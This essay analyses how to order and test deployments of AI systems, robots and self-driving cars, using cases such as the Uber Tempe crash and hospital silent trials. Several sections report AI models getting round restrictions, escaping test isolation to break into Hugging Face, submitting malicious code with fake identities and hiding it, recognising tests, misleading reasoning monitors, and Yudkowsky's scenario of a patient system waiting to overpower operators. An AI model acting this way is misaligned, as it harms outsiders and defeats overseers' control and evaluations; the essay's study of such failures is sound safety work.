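Most AI companies would find it strange to release a model as a public chatbot before giving it access to code internally, and there is a good argument against that order. Releasing a chatbot without tools may teach the developer almost nothing about what the model would do with access to code. Inside the company, staff can supervise the model closely and stop it, and OpenAI monitors all internal use of its frontier models. It would be better to stage permissions within the company. Employees could first let the model work on copies of their code, then let it propose changes that a person reviews, and give it access to training systems only much later. The developer could open the chatbot to the public between these stages.

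### A pause during internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a serious problem found during internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff monitored access, then suspended it after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed.

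The tests had missed the effects of persistence. When earlier models met a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI had also built many of its controls to check one action at a time, but over a long task the model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable and together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The model's memory for instructions also got worse as a task went on.

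More tests of the same length might not have helped OpenAI, because a long task puts the model in a different setting as well as giving it more time to misbehave. If a model had a 0.5% chance of misbehaving in any hour, 100 one-hour tests would have about a 39% chance of revealing the fault, the same as a single 100-hour task. But if the model misbehaved only after an hour of frustration, no number of short tests would reveal the fault.

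In one internal evaluation at OpenAI, the model got past its restrictions and posted its results on a public website. It had been told to share them only within the company, which conflicted with public instructions for the same task that asked for such a post. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already used the idea in their own work. The leak probably did little harm, because the idea was a better way to train a small language model, but OpenAI couldn't undo it.

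Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done, and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

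OpenAI restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging evidence about the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. It is weaker evidence about others, because the company chose the replays from past incidents, and a rare fault can easily go unseen in a few weeks of limited use. A model might also behave better than usual if it recognised a replay as a test.

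Still, the order worked, because the limited internal stage let OpenAI find a fault that earlier tests had missed before it gave many more people access. How safe that stage was depends on what the model could reach, and a model with destructive goals might have used the same hour to escape.

### The case for learning from release

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, learns from how people use it, and improves its safeguards before releasing the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment* lists this among OpenAI's core principles and contrasts it with relying on theory alone. The main argument for it is that no set of tests can reproduce everything a model will encounter in use. The long-running model supports this argument, as does the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew only after its public release.

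But the two cases support different policies, both of which can be called iterative deployment. OpenAI learned about the long-running model from a small group of its own staff, which is much easier to defend than learning about GPT-4o from hundreds of millions of people who hadn't agreed to help.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's post in March 2025, although he praised most of it. The post attributed the caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. According to Nolan, Brundage replied that the belief had played no part, and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned, in line with iterative deployment. He feared the company was preparing to dismiss concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

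Brundage objected to the rule for moving a model to the next stage, not to staged release itself. His point matters most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for a new model. Nobody can then prove that the model is safe or that it is dangerous, so the developer follows the default. If the default is to release, a developer can go through every stage in the right order and never be stopped. OpenAI later proposed requiring safety documents before training continues, which puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, as Brundage wanted.

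Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems often and changes little each time. After a large jump, the old system's record is a poor guide to the new one. Mythos Preview and the long-running model both suggest that a jump can be large in one dangerous respect even when a company releases models often, which weakens the argument developers can make that frequent releases keep the jumps small.

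Hamza Chaudhry, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, overstated the contrast with other industries when he called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry would be allowed to do. California let Cruise and Waymo learn on public streets, and the FDA used evidence from eight patients to approve Elevidys for boys who couldn't walk. But those companies first needed permission from regulators, who could withdraw it, so an AI company that decides alone still compares unfavourably with them.

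Staged release becomes more useful as models approach dangerous capabilities and as doubts about a developer's other safeguards grow. Most new models are only slightly more capable than those already available, so releasing them slowly prevents little misuse. A developer that tested its models thoroughly, left a margin for error and monitored users well might not need to stage their release. It was reasonable to doubt the value of staging when models offered criminals little help, though this assumed that the developer did everything else well. As models become more dangerous, even a sceptic could ask for a modest version, in which the developer at first withholds fine-tuning (further training by customers) and powerful tools, or gives them only to users it can watch closely.

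### Who decides, and who waits

Each week of waiting costs a developer revenue and may let a rival get ahead. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on long-term safety, complained when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff in September 2026 a voluntary pause that rival companies would join. A joint pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, but Siddiqui notes that the companies may find it hard to agree.

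Commercial motives can also slow a release. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan that September because it was short of computing power. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has restricted a model out of caution, to save capacity or, as some suspected with GPT-2, to make it sound impressive.

Independent assessors could help with this. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Assessors who can examine models but can't block their deployment give the public better information without changing who decides.

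Restricting access also means choosing who gets protection. Anthropic selected the Glasswing partners. Many were large American companies, and some sell security products that compete with those of firms that had to wait for access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Attackers could use a comparable model against a small hospital with its own booking system before the hospital had access to one.

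The inequality is smaller than the list of partners suggests, because organisations that maintain shared software pass on their repairs to its users. When the Linux kernel's maintainers fix a flaw, the small hospital is safer as soon as it installs the update. Its booking system doesn't benefit, because no partner maintains it. When Anthropic launched the programme, it announced $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It has since admitted more organisations, and Mythos 5.2 costs about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview did. If the aim is to protect those who would suffer most, the next places should go to organisations that can't rely on others to repair their software.

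These stages stop working, and the defenders' head start ends, if another company publishes the weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run a model) of an equally capable model. The flaws that defenders have already repaired stay repaired, which is a good reason to judge a head start by the number of flaws repaired.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights faces a harder version of the problem OpenAI had with GPT-2. Open weights let outside researchers study the model closely and let people use it without sending their data to the developer. But users can remove many of the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back. The developer can still proceed in stages before publication, starting with isolated tests and then giving hosted access to growing groups of users. But hosted access tests the model with its safeguards in place, so before publishing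 the weights, the developer would also need to know what people could do with the model after removing those safeguards.

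## Can tests stand in for high-consequence settings?

To learn what people could do with a model after removing its safeguards, a developer can remove them itself and run the model in isolation. The delivery robot company could build a mock junction with confusing lights and moving buses but no passengers. Both tests aim to keep the difficulty of a dangerous setting while avoiding most of the consequences. Engineers have five main ways of doing this.

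| Method | What limits the harm | Faults it can reveal | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software takes the place of the world | Wrong decisions in situations engineers can describe, however rare | Faults that depend on something the simulator lacks |
| Closed course | Only staff are on the site | Physical faults, such as weak brakes or a sensor that glare blinds | Faults that depend on how strangers behave, or that need thousands of runs to appear |
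| Shadow operation | The system decides but somebody else acts | Wrong decisions on real cases, in their usual mixture | Anything the system's own actions would have caused |
| Human supervision | A person can step in | Faults that appear only when the system really acts | Failures that the person prevents or doesn't notice |
| Adversarial testing | Isolation, or testers who agree to do no damage | Rare faults that somebody can trigger on purpose | Faults nobody thinks of looking for |

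### Simulation and closed courses

Simulation makes up for a shortage of exposure. The robot company can run the Tallinn crossing a million times, changing the brightness of the advertisement each time. A fault that appears once in 100,000 real trips will probably turn up, but only if the simulator contains whatever triggers it. If the programmers drew the advertisement as a plain rectangle that gives off no light, a fault triggered by its light won't appear in any of the million runs.

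Extra simulator runs can't reveal faults that appear only under conditions the simulator doesn't reproduce. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a robot has a serious fault, and the simulator reproduces the conditions behind 70% of possible serious faults. Even if testing finds every one of those faults, a robot that passes still has a 23% chance of having a serious fault. More runs wouldn't lower that figure, but adding a missing condition to the simulator, such as glare, might.

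On a closed course, the glare and the brakes are real, so the company can discover that its robot takes twice as long to stop on wet leaves. But each run takes staff and time, and engineers have to know which events to stage. An employee who steps in front of a robot on cue doesn't move like a stranger rushing to catch a bus. Waymo's freeway tests included flooding, but they didn't prevent its later floodwater recall.

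### Shadow operation in hospitals

Shadow operation uses real cases, so testers don't have to imagine what the AI system will face. In hospitals, where this is called a silent trial, the system receives each new patient's data and makes a prediction that the doctors don't see. Researchers later compare the prediction with what turned out to be true.

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection* (Campanella et al., 2025) describes such a trial. The system predicts from images of a lung tumour whether it has a mutation in a gene called EGFR, which some drugs target. Hospitals can check for the mutation with a rapid molecular test, but this uses up tissue that they also need for more accurate genetic sequencing. The researchers developed and tested the system on 8,461 stored slides. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it would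 score a random tumour with the mutation higher than a random tumour without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.847 on slides from the hospital where they developed the system and 0.870 on slides from elsewhere.

The silent trial then tested it on new patients' samples as they arrived, and it scored 0.890. The researchers calculated that hospitals using it could skip up to 43% of the rapid tests without losing accuracy. This is good evidence about the predictions but weaker evidence about what would happen once doctors saw them, because a doctor who trusts a confident but wrong score might not order the sequencing that would have corrected it.

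*The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier silent trial that revealed a serious fault in a system for predicting which babies with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. On the same scale, the system's score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The babies' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for this, the system scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. In the terms of the earlier model, the silent trial had a high detection probability and did almost no harm, because no doctor acted on a bad prediction.

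When a silent system is right and the doctors are wrong, patients don't benefit because nobody acts on its warning. Like testing software on copied requests, silent testing suits a single prediction much better than a long series of actions. If a courier pushes the robot across the night junction when its software would have waited, the cameras then record the courier's trip instead of the one the software would have made.

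### The safety driver in Tempe

To see the results of a system's own actions, a company has to let it act, usually with a person ready to take over. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside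 a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before responding, because false alarms would have caused unnecessary hard braking. The company had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. Uber relied on the operator to deal with such situations, but she was looking at her phone, as she had done repeatedly during the trip. She looked up about a second before the car struck Herzberg and braked after the impact.

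The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

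Complacency makes supervision weakest when a company most wants to rely on it. A self-driving car that makes a mistake every ten minutes keeps its operator alert. After months of fixes, it may make one every few weeks. The operator then pays less attention, even though the remaining mistakes are the ones the company knows least about.

Distracted supervisors can have a large effect on the ordering of stages. The earlier table gave the crowded square 3 units of harm without supervision and 0.1 with an employee beside each robot. If the employee is distracted a third of the time, the supervised stage does about 1.07 units of harm, slightly more than the unsupervised campus. Its harm per detection rises from 0.25 to about 2.3. It should still go first in that example, but a company that assumed constant attention would underestimate its harm by a factor of about ten.

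After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, restored Volvo's braking and removed the one-second delay. It also replayed the crash in simulation with new software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Simulation is well suited to a check like this because the engineers knew which scene to recreate, but they hadn't thought of that scene before Herzberg's death.

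### Tests that reached the outside world

Adversarial testing is meant to find faults that engineers haven't thought of. People, or other AI systems, try to make the system fail, and in a week they may find a fault that ordinary users would trigger once in ten years. The results don't show how often the fault would appear in normal use. Even if testers find nothing, a more patient attacker might still succeed.

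Developers often test an AI model with some safeguards switched off to learn the worst it could do. The test's isolation may then be the only limit on the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with reduced safeguards and in environments meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this.

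The models were pursuing a very narrow goal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, though the agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but had read online that the test also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

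A stage can reveal a fault without protecting anyone if the person who notices it and the person who decides whether to proceed don't talk to each other. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how serious the problem was. Staff repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. By 11 July, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July.

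OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed its frontier training runs and tightened its isolation and internet controls. It gave more computing power to systems that monitor models' written reasoning, and set stricter alignment requirements for every stage of a model's life cycle. OpenAI (2026) accepted in its first statement that the new controls would slow its research.

That same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident that involved no escape. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the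 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July and was caught by general security monitoring on 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

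UK AISI gave several reasons. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible to complete without going out of bounds. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary. UK AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It now requires a justification for internet access in each test and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

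In other tests, the isolation failed by accident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an exercise whose organisers left OpenAI's models online. The models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic found four similar incidents with its own models. In each, the model was told it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious.

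A test with the safeguards off is a deployment setting with its own difficulty and consequence. The same test environment can be low-consequence for one model and high-consequence for its successor. A developer should therefore reassess whether the environment is secure enough for each much more capable model.

### Yudkowsky's argument

All these failures involve a weak test or weak protection, and developers can improve both. A test may also mislead because the system behaves differently in it than it would in a high-consequence setting. The system may behave well in the test because it has little to gain by behaving badly, just as a cashier who would never steal £5 might still steal £5 million. It may also behave well because it recognises the test.

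Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, drew a bleak conclusion from this possibility in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). His argument about early settings runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone, so the first attempt to run one at a dangerous level has to go right.
2. Developers can't learn by trial and error at that level. They must train and test the system where a failure is survivable, and rely on its good behaviour carrying over.
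3. Dangerous conditions differ greatly from safe ones. A more capable system has options it never had before, and may think in new ways.
4. Some faults have no occasion to appear in safe conditions. A system gains nothing from trying to overpower its operators until it expects to succeed, and if it understands this, it may behave well on purpose until then.
5. Developers can stage an imitation of that opportunity and train the system to refuse it. But this may produce only a superficial correction, which fails when the system becomes much more capable.

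If all five premises hold, a long safe record is weak evidence of how a system will behave in its first dangerous setting. The argument depends most on the fourth premise. The delivery robot may also have a fault that only night junctions trigger, but it doesn't choose when the fault appears, so a good enough mock junction will expose it. A system that can tell the mock junction from the real one could pass at every mock junction its developer builds.

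The argument can matter even if some of its premises are false. Someone who doubts that an AI could kill everyone may still accept that a system trusted with a company's payments could behave well only while the sums are small. The fifth premise is the most speculative, since nobody has trained a system of the kind Yudkowsky describes and then watched the correction fail.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he denied that developers can learn nothing useful before it. He argued that researchers can produce smaller versions of the same failures and test which remedies work, as they do in other sciences.

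His reply supports raising the stakes gradually. Suppose a developer thinks its new system has a 60% chance of being sound, a 30% chance of being misaligned and impulsive, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and patient. Gradually raising the stakes has a 90% chance of exposing an impulsive system before the last step, because it takes opportunities as they come, but won't expose a patient one, which waits for the last step. If the developer goes straight to the highest stakes, it has a 40% chance of trusting a misaligned system with them. Gradual steps reduce this to 13%, which is a strong reason to prefer them.

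But 10 of those 13 percentage points come from the patient system, and more steps of the same kind won't reduce them. After a clean record, the chance that the system is misaligned and patient rises from 10% to about 14%, because the record has ruled out most impulsive systems. The clean record also makes people more willing to take the last step. Christiano conceded part of this, since he thought nothing would force developers to solve the problem before they built something dangerous.

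The disagreement is therefore about how well a patient system could judge when it could succeed. If it sometimes overestimated its chances, it would act too soon and fail, and small steps would give it more opportunities to make that mistake. If it judged well, or if its abilities jumped between steps, the developer might get no warning.

### What the replays found

AISI's incident partly tests these ideas, because Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it believed that, its behaviour might be weak evidence of what it would do to people it knew were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation.

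During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced its misleading words, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from the edited summary on a simulated internet, so that nobody could be hurt. Separately, they asked it direct questions about what it was doing.

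With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16, it continued the attack, or at least prepared one, in all 25 runs. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction changed its behaviour far more than the added facts did, though the facts should have been enough.

The model also reasoned badly about whether the maintainer was real. It treated a file for AI coding tools as evidence of a trap, although many human programmers have one, and the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. All the mistakes that the researchers classified as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Anthropic found the same bias in its own Mythos 5 incident. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown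 single pieces of evidence without the rest of the task. Unambiguous evidence did make the model stop in that incident, though.

Other models had similar problems. In the replays, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

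At least for Mythos 5, these results count against one version of Yudkowsky's worry, that a model would behave well in tests but badly in the world. Mythos 5 behaved badly in both, and telling it that the stakes were real made little difference. It also misbehaved early and clumsily, like the impulsive system in the example. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the fault because none of them combined a hacking exercise, mixed signs about whether the setting was real, and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since tried to fill this ordinary gap in testing.

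Finding no evidence that a system is waiting for higher stakes before it misbehaves can't rule out that it is, because a system that was waiting would also produce no such evidence. The newer models are harder to interpret.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

If a model notices that a test environment is simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is. But it may also notice that somebody is testing its alignment and behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues measured both in a second experiment, with 100 invented hacking exercises in which a model could attack an outsider.

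| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | What the model's reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Suspected an alignment test in 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated that its tool results were fake in 89% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated that its tool results were fake in 24% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |

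Opus 5.5 may be better aligned than Mythos 5, better at spotting a test, or both. The researchers say they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment. Similarly, Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it correctly thought they were harmless, though they still broke the rules of the exercise.

A test can still be useful when a model recognises it, because the model may behave as it would anyway, just as a driver may drive normally during a driving test. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. Schoen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, after training OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The training cut the model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found causal evidence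 that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

The difference affects how much we can infer from a clean result. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent and recognising a test did not affect its behaviour, we could be 95% confident that its rate in such exercises was below about 1%. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognised 180 of the runs as tests, only the other 120 would be evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, and the limit would rise to about 2.5%. If it recognised all 300, the results would set no limit on its rate elsewhere.

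Making tests more realistic helps, but models are good at finding clues that they are being tested. In April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an AI agent in one of the institute's isolated environments identified the institute by name, despite precautions against this. Researchers also have trouble measuring how often models suspect a test. When they asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment testing, although it had raised the idea in only 2% of runs while working. Some of the 45% may be guesses prompted by the question.

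These counts depend mostly on models writing down what they think, which Anthropic notes they don't always do. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify such reasoning, since it comes from the models under study, but that it was crucial to understanding the incident at all. A low count of recognised tests is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't recognise them. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based on 25 expert interviews, about how oversight of AI systems could weaken as the systems become more capable.

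Reasoning that looks honest can still mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed its Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught it.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model calls the test a simulation. The July incidents support this, since Mythos 5 also called the situation a simulation when the targets were real. OpenAI has found models suggesting that they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real. At a million tasks, that would be 7,600. A model that does harm only when it thinks nothing is real will eventually mistake a real situation for a simulated one, and the developer can't count on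 being the one who corrects it.

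## What should an ordering policy optimise?

After testing, the delivery robot company still has to choose where to deploy first. In the earlier example, deploying on the quiet campus had a 0.1 probability of revealing the robot's fault and caused 1 unit of harm, while deploying in the crowded square had a 0.6 probability and caused 3 units. Starting in the square caused less harm on average, but a company could reasonably care about something other than the average and might then start elsewhere.

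Suppose that an irreversible accident can happen only in the square, because a robot could knock over and kill a frail person in the crowd. If the fault is still present, the chance of such an accident during the stage is 1%. The 3 units of harm don't include this accident. The company could also open both places at once.

| Plan | Expected harm | Chance of a fatal accident | Chance of finding the fault in the opening stage | Who waits for the service |
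|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus first | 3.7 | 0.9% | 10% | Customers in the square |
| Square first | 3.4 | 1% | 60% | Customers on campus |
| Both at once | 4.0 | 1% | 64% | Nobody |

No plan is best in every column. These figures assume that the fault exists. Starting on the campus cuts the chance of a fatal accident by a tenth, because engineers have a 10% chance of finding and repairing the fault before the robots reach the square.

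### Harm and ruin

To minimise expected harm, a company multiplies each possible harm by its probability, adds up the results for everyone affected and picks the plan with the smallest total. An injury counts the same whoever suffers it. If many companies make many such choices, this method also leads to the least harm overall. Its weakness is that one enormous loss counts the same as many small losses that add up to the same amount.

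The company could try to include the fatal accident in its total. Starting on the campus causes 0.3 more units of ordinary harm than starting in the square but lowers the chance of a death by 0.1 percentage points, so it is better only if a death counts as more than 300 units. Few people could say with confidence whether it should.

A company could instead minimise the risk of ruin, the probability that total losses pass a limit from which there is no recovery. The best reason to do so is that every other benefit of a careful rollout depends on surviving the early stages. Small risks also add up, so a company that runs 50 stages, each with a 1% chance of an irrecoverable accident, has about a 40% chance of at least one.

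Taken alone, though, this aim would justify almost any amount of ordinary harm to cut the risk of ruin from 0.9% to 0.89%, and never deploying anything would satisfy it best. The company also has to say whose ruin it means. The robotaxi industry recovered from Cruise's 2023 collision and what followed, but Cruise didn't. A pedestrian's death is irrecoverable even if it barely affects the company's finances.

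### Detection and access

A policy of earliest detection maximises the chance of finding the fault by a given date. It appeals most to people who think the important faults will appear only in real use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, explains that in this case the usual argument for precaution reverses, because adopting AI sooner reveals both its benefits and its harms earlier.

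But finding a fault is useful only because it prevents later harm. Of the options in the table, opening the campus and the square together gives the best chance of early detection but also does the most harm. The company could find the fault even sooner by sending a thousand robots into traffic. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans instead argues for more small-scale experiments, which could reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

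A policy of fastest access minimises the time people wait for the benefits, giving more weight to those who would gain more. It counts delay as a harm, which is right if the product would prevent deaths or cure a disease. Counting delay can favour either order, depending on who loses more by waiting. Suppose a stage lasts three months, and waiting that long loses people in the square 0.1 units and students 0.5. The total loss is then 3.7 + 0.1 = 3.8 if the company starts on the campus and 3.4 + 0.5 = 3.9 if it starts in the square. If people in the square instead lose 0.5 and students 0.1, the totals are 4.2 for starting on the campus and 3.5 for starting in the square.

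Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a technology more slowly when its productivity grows faster, if the damage it could do is proportional to its productivity gains. For example, a powerful AI agent with access to a company's accounts can save more time than a weak one, but it can also lose more money.

### RAND's estimate of what waiting costs

The best-known attempt to measure the harm caused by delay concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared three policies for when to let consumers use the cars. One allowed them when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer.

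Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people switched to autonomous cars, how fast those cars improved, how much more people drove and whether ordinary cars became safer too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair of scenarios in detail.

| | Introduce early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
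| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions studied, according to a report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. In the long term, no scenario in the study had fewer deaths under policies that delayed their introduction.

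RAND argues that widespread use would help the cars improve faster, because they would encounter more roads and weather. But in the table the early cars become 90% safer only five years before the late ones do. Much of the gain probably comes from the 20-year head start in replacing human drivers, so the example supports using a car once it is safer than a human driver, and gives weaker support for using one in order to learn. It also doesn't address whether to start in a suburb or a city centre.

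The model in Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) calculates deaths from users' assumptions about how fast people will adopt self-driving cars and how fast the cars will improve. It doesn't predict either rate. Agreement across 500 scenarios is therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular guess about adoption, but not that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale, which every scenario assumes. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to establish that they were safer before widespread use. She also disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND states that neither he nor those companies influenced the report.

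The researchers themselves raised the objection that early deaths could destroy public trust. Kalra said a major backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, so the right policy was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. Groves feared the technology could be "put on ice for 20 years", according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

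The backlash would have to be both likely and severe to reverse the result. Suppose it ended the technology for good, so that early introduction saved nobody, while waiting carried no such risk. Using RAND's two totals, early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded about 47%. So far, the worst crashes have ended or damaged individual companies' programmes, such as Uber's and Cruise's, while Waymo has continued to grow.

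A good safety record doesn't guarantee trust. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) reports a survey in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust a ride in a self-driving vehicle and 61% said they would be afraid. At the time, Waymo was reporting that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Some proponents argue that figures like these make it a moral duty to deploy the cars. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, replies that reducing total harm is only the starting point.

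### Does postponing a hard setting prevent harm or move it?

If the company skipped the campus, deployment in the square would cause 3 units of harm. Starting on the campus prevents only 0.3 of those units, delays the other 2.7, and adds 1 unit on the campus. Waiting prevents harm only to the extent that something improves in the meantime.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar distinction to frontier AI. The danger from operating a model grows with each month of use, while the danger from advancing to a more capable model depends on the size of the advance. If a developer makes the same advance more slowly, the danger of advancing stays the same and the developer operates dangerous models for longer. The delay makes people safer only if safety researchers use the time well.

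American states have tested postponement on millions of teenagers through graduated driver licensing, which Florida introduced in 1996. New drivers first practise with a licensed adult. They may then drive alone, but until they get a full licence, most states restrict driving at night or with several young passengers. In most states these rules cover only people under 18, so a teenager who waits until 18 can skip the stages.

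Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall studied fatal crashes in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. Where licensing programmes restricted both night driving and passengers, 16-year-olds had 26% fewer fatal crashes than where there was no programme, but 18-year-olds had 12% more (results reproduced in State of Connecticut, 2011).

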